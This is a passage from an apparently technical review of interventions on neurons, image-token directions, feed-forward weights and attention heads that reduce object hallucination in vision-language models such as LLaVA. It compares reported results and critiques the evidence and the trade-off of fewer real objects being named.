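| Random neurons off | 95.2 | 48.5 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 95.2 | 50.5 |
| Random neurons doubled | 95.2 | 47.7 |

These neurons seem to help LLaVA detect that something is missing. Switching them off makes it accept more false descriptions, and doubling their activity makes it accept slightly fewer, with no loss of accuracy on true ones. This is good evidence that the neurons play a causal role on ordinary inputs, though the random neurons used for comparison were not matched for activity. Kim and colleagues also selected the neurons using the same questions they used to test them, which may inflate the effect.

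Doubling has little practical benefit, adding only 15 correct answers out of 600. LLaVA still accepted about half of the false descriptions, so most of these errors must involve something other than weak activity in the 900 neurons.

### Removing an object's direction from the image tokens

Other methods change directions in the model's vectors instead of neurons. An early example is Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. To remove a chair from LLaVA's description, they ran the word "chair" through the language model and took its internal vector $t$ from a middle layer. At each image token whose vector $k$ points partly in the same direction, they made the change

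$$k'=k-\alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this edit removes exactly the part of $k$ that lies along $t$. Jiang and colleagues used 3.5 in LLaVA and 1.5 in InstructBLIP. If a token has a component of 2 along "chair", the LLaVA setting changes that component to −5, so the edit pushes the token away from "chair" instead of only removing the "chair" component. This is similar to setting a sparse-autoencoder unit to a negative value.

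Even so, editing out objects one at a time removed 86.0 per cent of the hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions, but only 6.9 per cent of the real ones. In InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3 and 16.2 per cent. Hallucinated objects also had lower probabilities under the logit lens. Both results suggest that the image tokens represent hallucinated objects more weakly than real ones.

The model may also score hallucinated words only slightly above the alternatives, so almost any change to the picture's vectors would remove them. Removing the direction of an unrelated object and counting how many hallucinations disappear would test this.

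Those experiments used human labels to identify hallucinated objects. To automate this step, Jiang and colleagues removed every mentioned object whose highest logit-lens probability, across all patches and layers, was below a threshold. On 500 photographs, the number of hallucinated objects fell from 583 to 444 in LLaVA and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP. Very strong edits removed both real and hallucinated objects and made the captions nonsensical.

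### Damping directions in the feed-forward weights

Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, made a permanent change to the weights instead. They took pictures with two captions each, one with hallucinations and one that people had corrected. For each pair they averaged the model's internal vectors over each caption and subtracted one average from the other. They then found the directions along which these differences are largest, with a strength $\lambda$ for each direction, and multiplied the feed-forward output weights by a filter that scales each direction by

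$$f(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\lambda}.$$

If $\alpha$ is set so that the strongest direction keeps 10 per cent of its size, a direction with a tenth of that strength keeps 53 per cent, and one with a hundredth keeps 92 per cent. The filter changes the output row of every neuron in layers 16 to 32, so it doesn't require identifying particular neurons.

The share of short captions with a hallucinated object fell from 19.5 to 15.5 per cent in LLaVA-1.5, from 28.1 to 17.8 in MiniGPT-4 and from 20.6 to 15.4 in mPLUG-Owl2. Ali and colleagues write that they set the filter's strength from $\lambda$ alone, without looking at benchmark results. But their rule should give a single value for each model, and they used $\alpha=70$ for captions and 6 for POPE.

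They also conclude that hallucination directions arise mainly in the deeper layers, but their own comparison doesn't support this well. On a set of questions that require general knowledge, filtering layers 16 to 32 raised LLaVA's accuracy from 72.49 to 75.46 per cent. Filtering only layers 16 to 24 raised it to 72.58, and filtering only layers 24 to 32 left it unchanged. Filtering layers 8 to 16 did slightly better than either, at 72.84. The benefit apparently requires changes across many layers, so it can't be traced to a particular place.

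### Fewer false objects and fewer true ones

Most of these methods also make the model report fewer real objects. The published precision and F1 scores for Ali and colleagues' filter on adversarial POPE imply that LLaVA recognised about 88 per cent of present objects without the filter and 85 per cent with it. Hallucinated objects fell from about 40 to 34 per cent.

Kim and colleagues' detector has a larger cost. It uses the activations of the mismatch neurons to judge whether each word in a question fits the picture, then replaces the model's answer with "no" if any word fails and with "yes" otherwise. On adversarial POPE, the results were:

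| Model | Absent objects affirmed (%) | Present objects recognised (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31.2 → 8.5 | 90.7 → 78.2 | 79.8 → 84.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 45.2 → 7.5 | 92.9 → 73.7 | 73.8 → 83.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 34.8 → 7.7 | 84.7 → 72.4 | 74.9 → 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.7 → 10.1 | 85.1 → 78.0 | 82.2 → 84.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 10.9 → 5.5 | 84.6 → 76.5 | 86.8 → 85.5 |

The exchange is worthwhile for models that say "yes" too readily, but it makes Qwen2-VL less accurate overall.

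The same loss occurs in free descriptions. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, intervened on 32 attention heads. They had shortlisted most of these heads because the heads attend less to the picture around hallucinated words. On 400 new photographs, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37 to 23 per cent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78 to 70 per cent. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) reports a similar loss, from 58.5 to 51.6 per cent, after ablating a circuit in the first layer of a model that represents images as discrete tokens.

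Jiang and colleagues' edit is the main exception. When they removed all hallucinated objects at once with the help of human labels, the number of correctly named objects stayed almost the same. Lyu and colleagues' steering also avoided this trade-off on POPE, but it acts on image-encoder units rather than language-model neurons.

An intervention that removes some real objects from captions may still do more than shorten them. In Sandhu and colleagues' test, hallucinated objects fell from 15.6 to 9.6 per cent of all objects mentioned, so the model dropped false objects at a higher rate than real ones. But shortening captions could also lower that percentage, because a model may well name the most obvious objects first and the doubtful ones later. *Where Hallucinations Live* corrects for caption length and still finds that hallucination falls by 2.4 percentage points.
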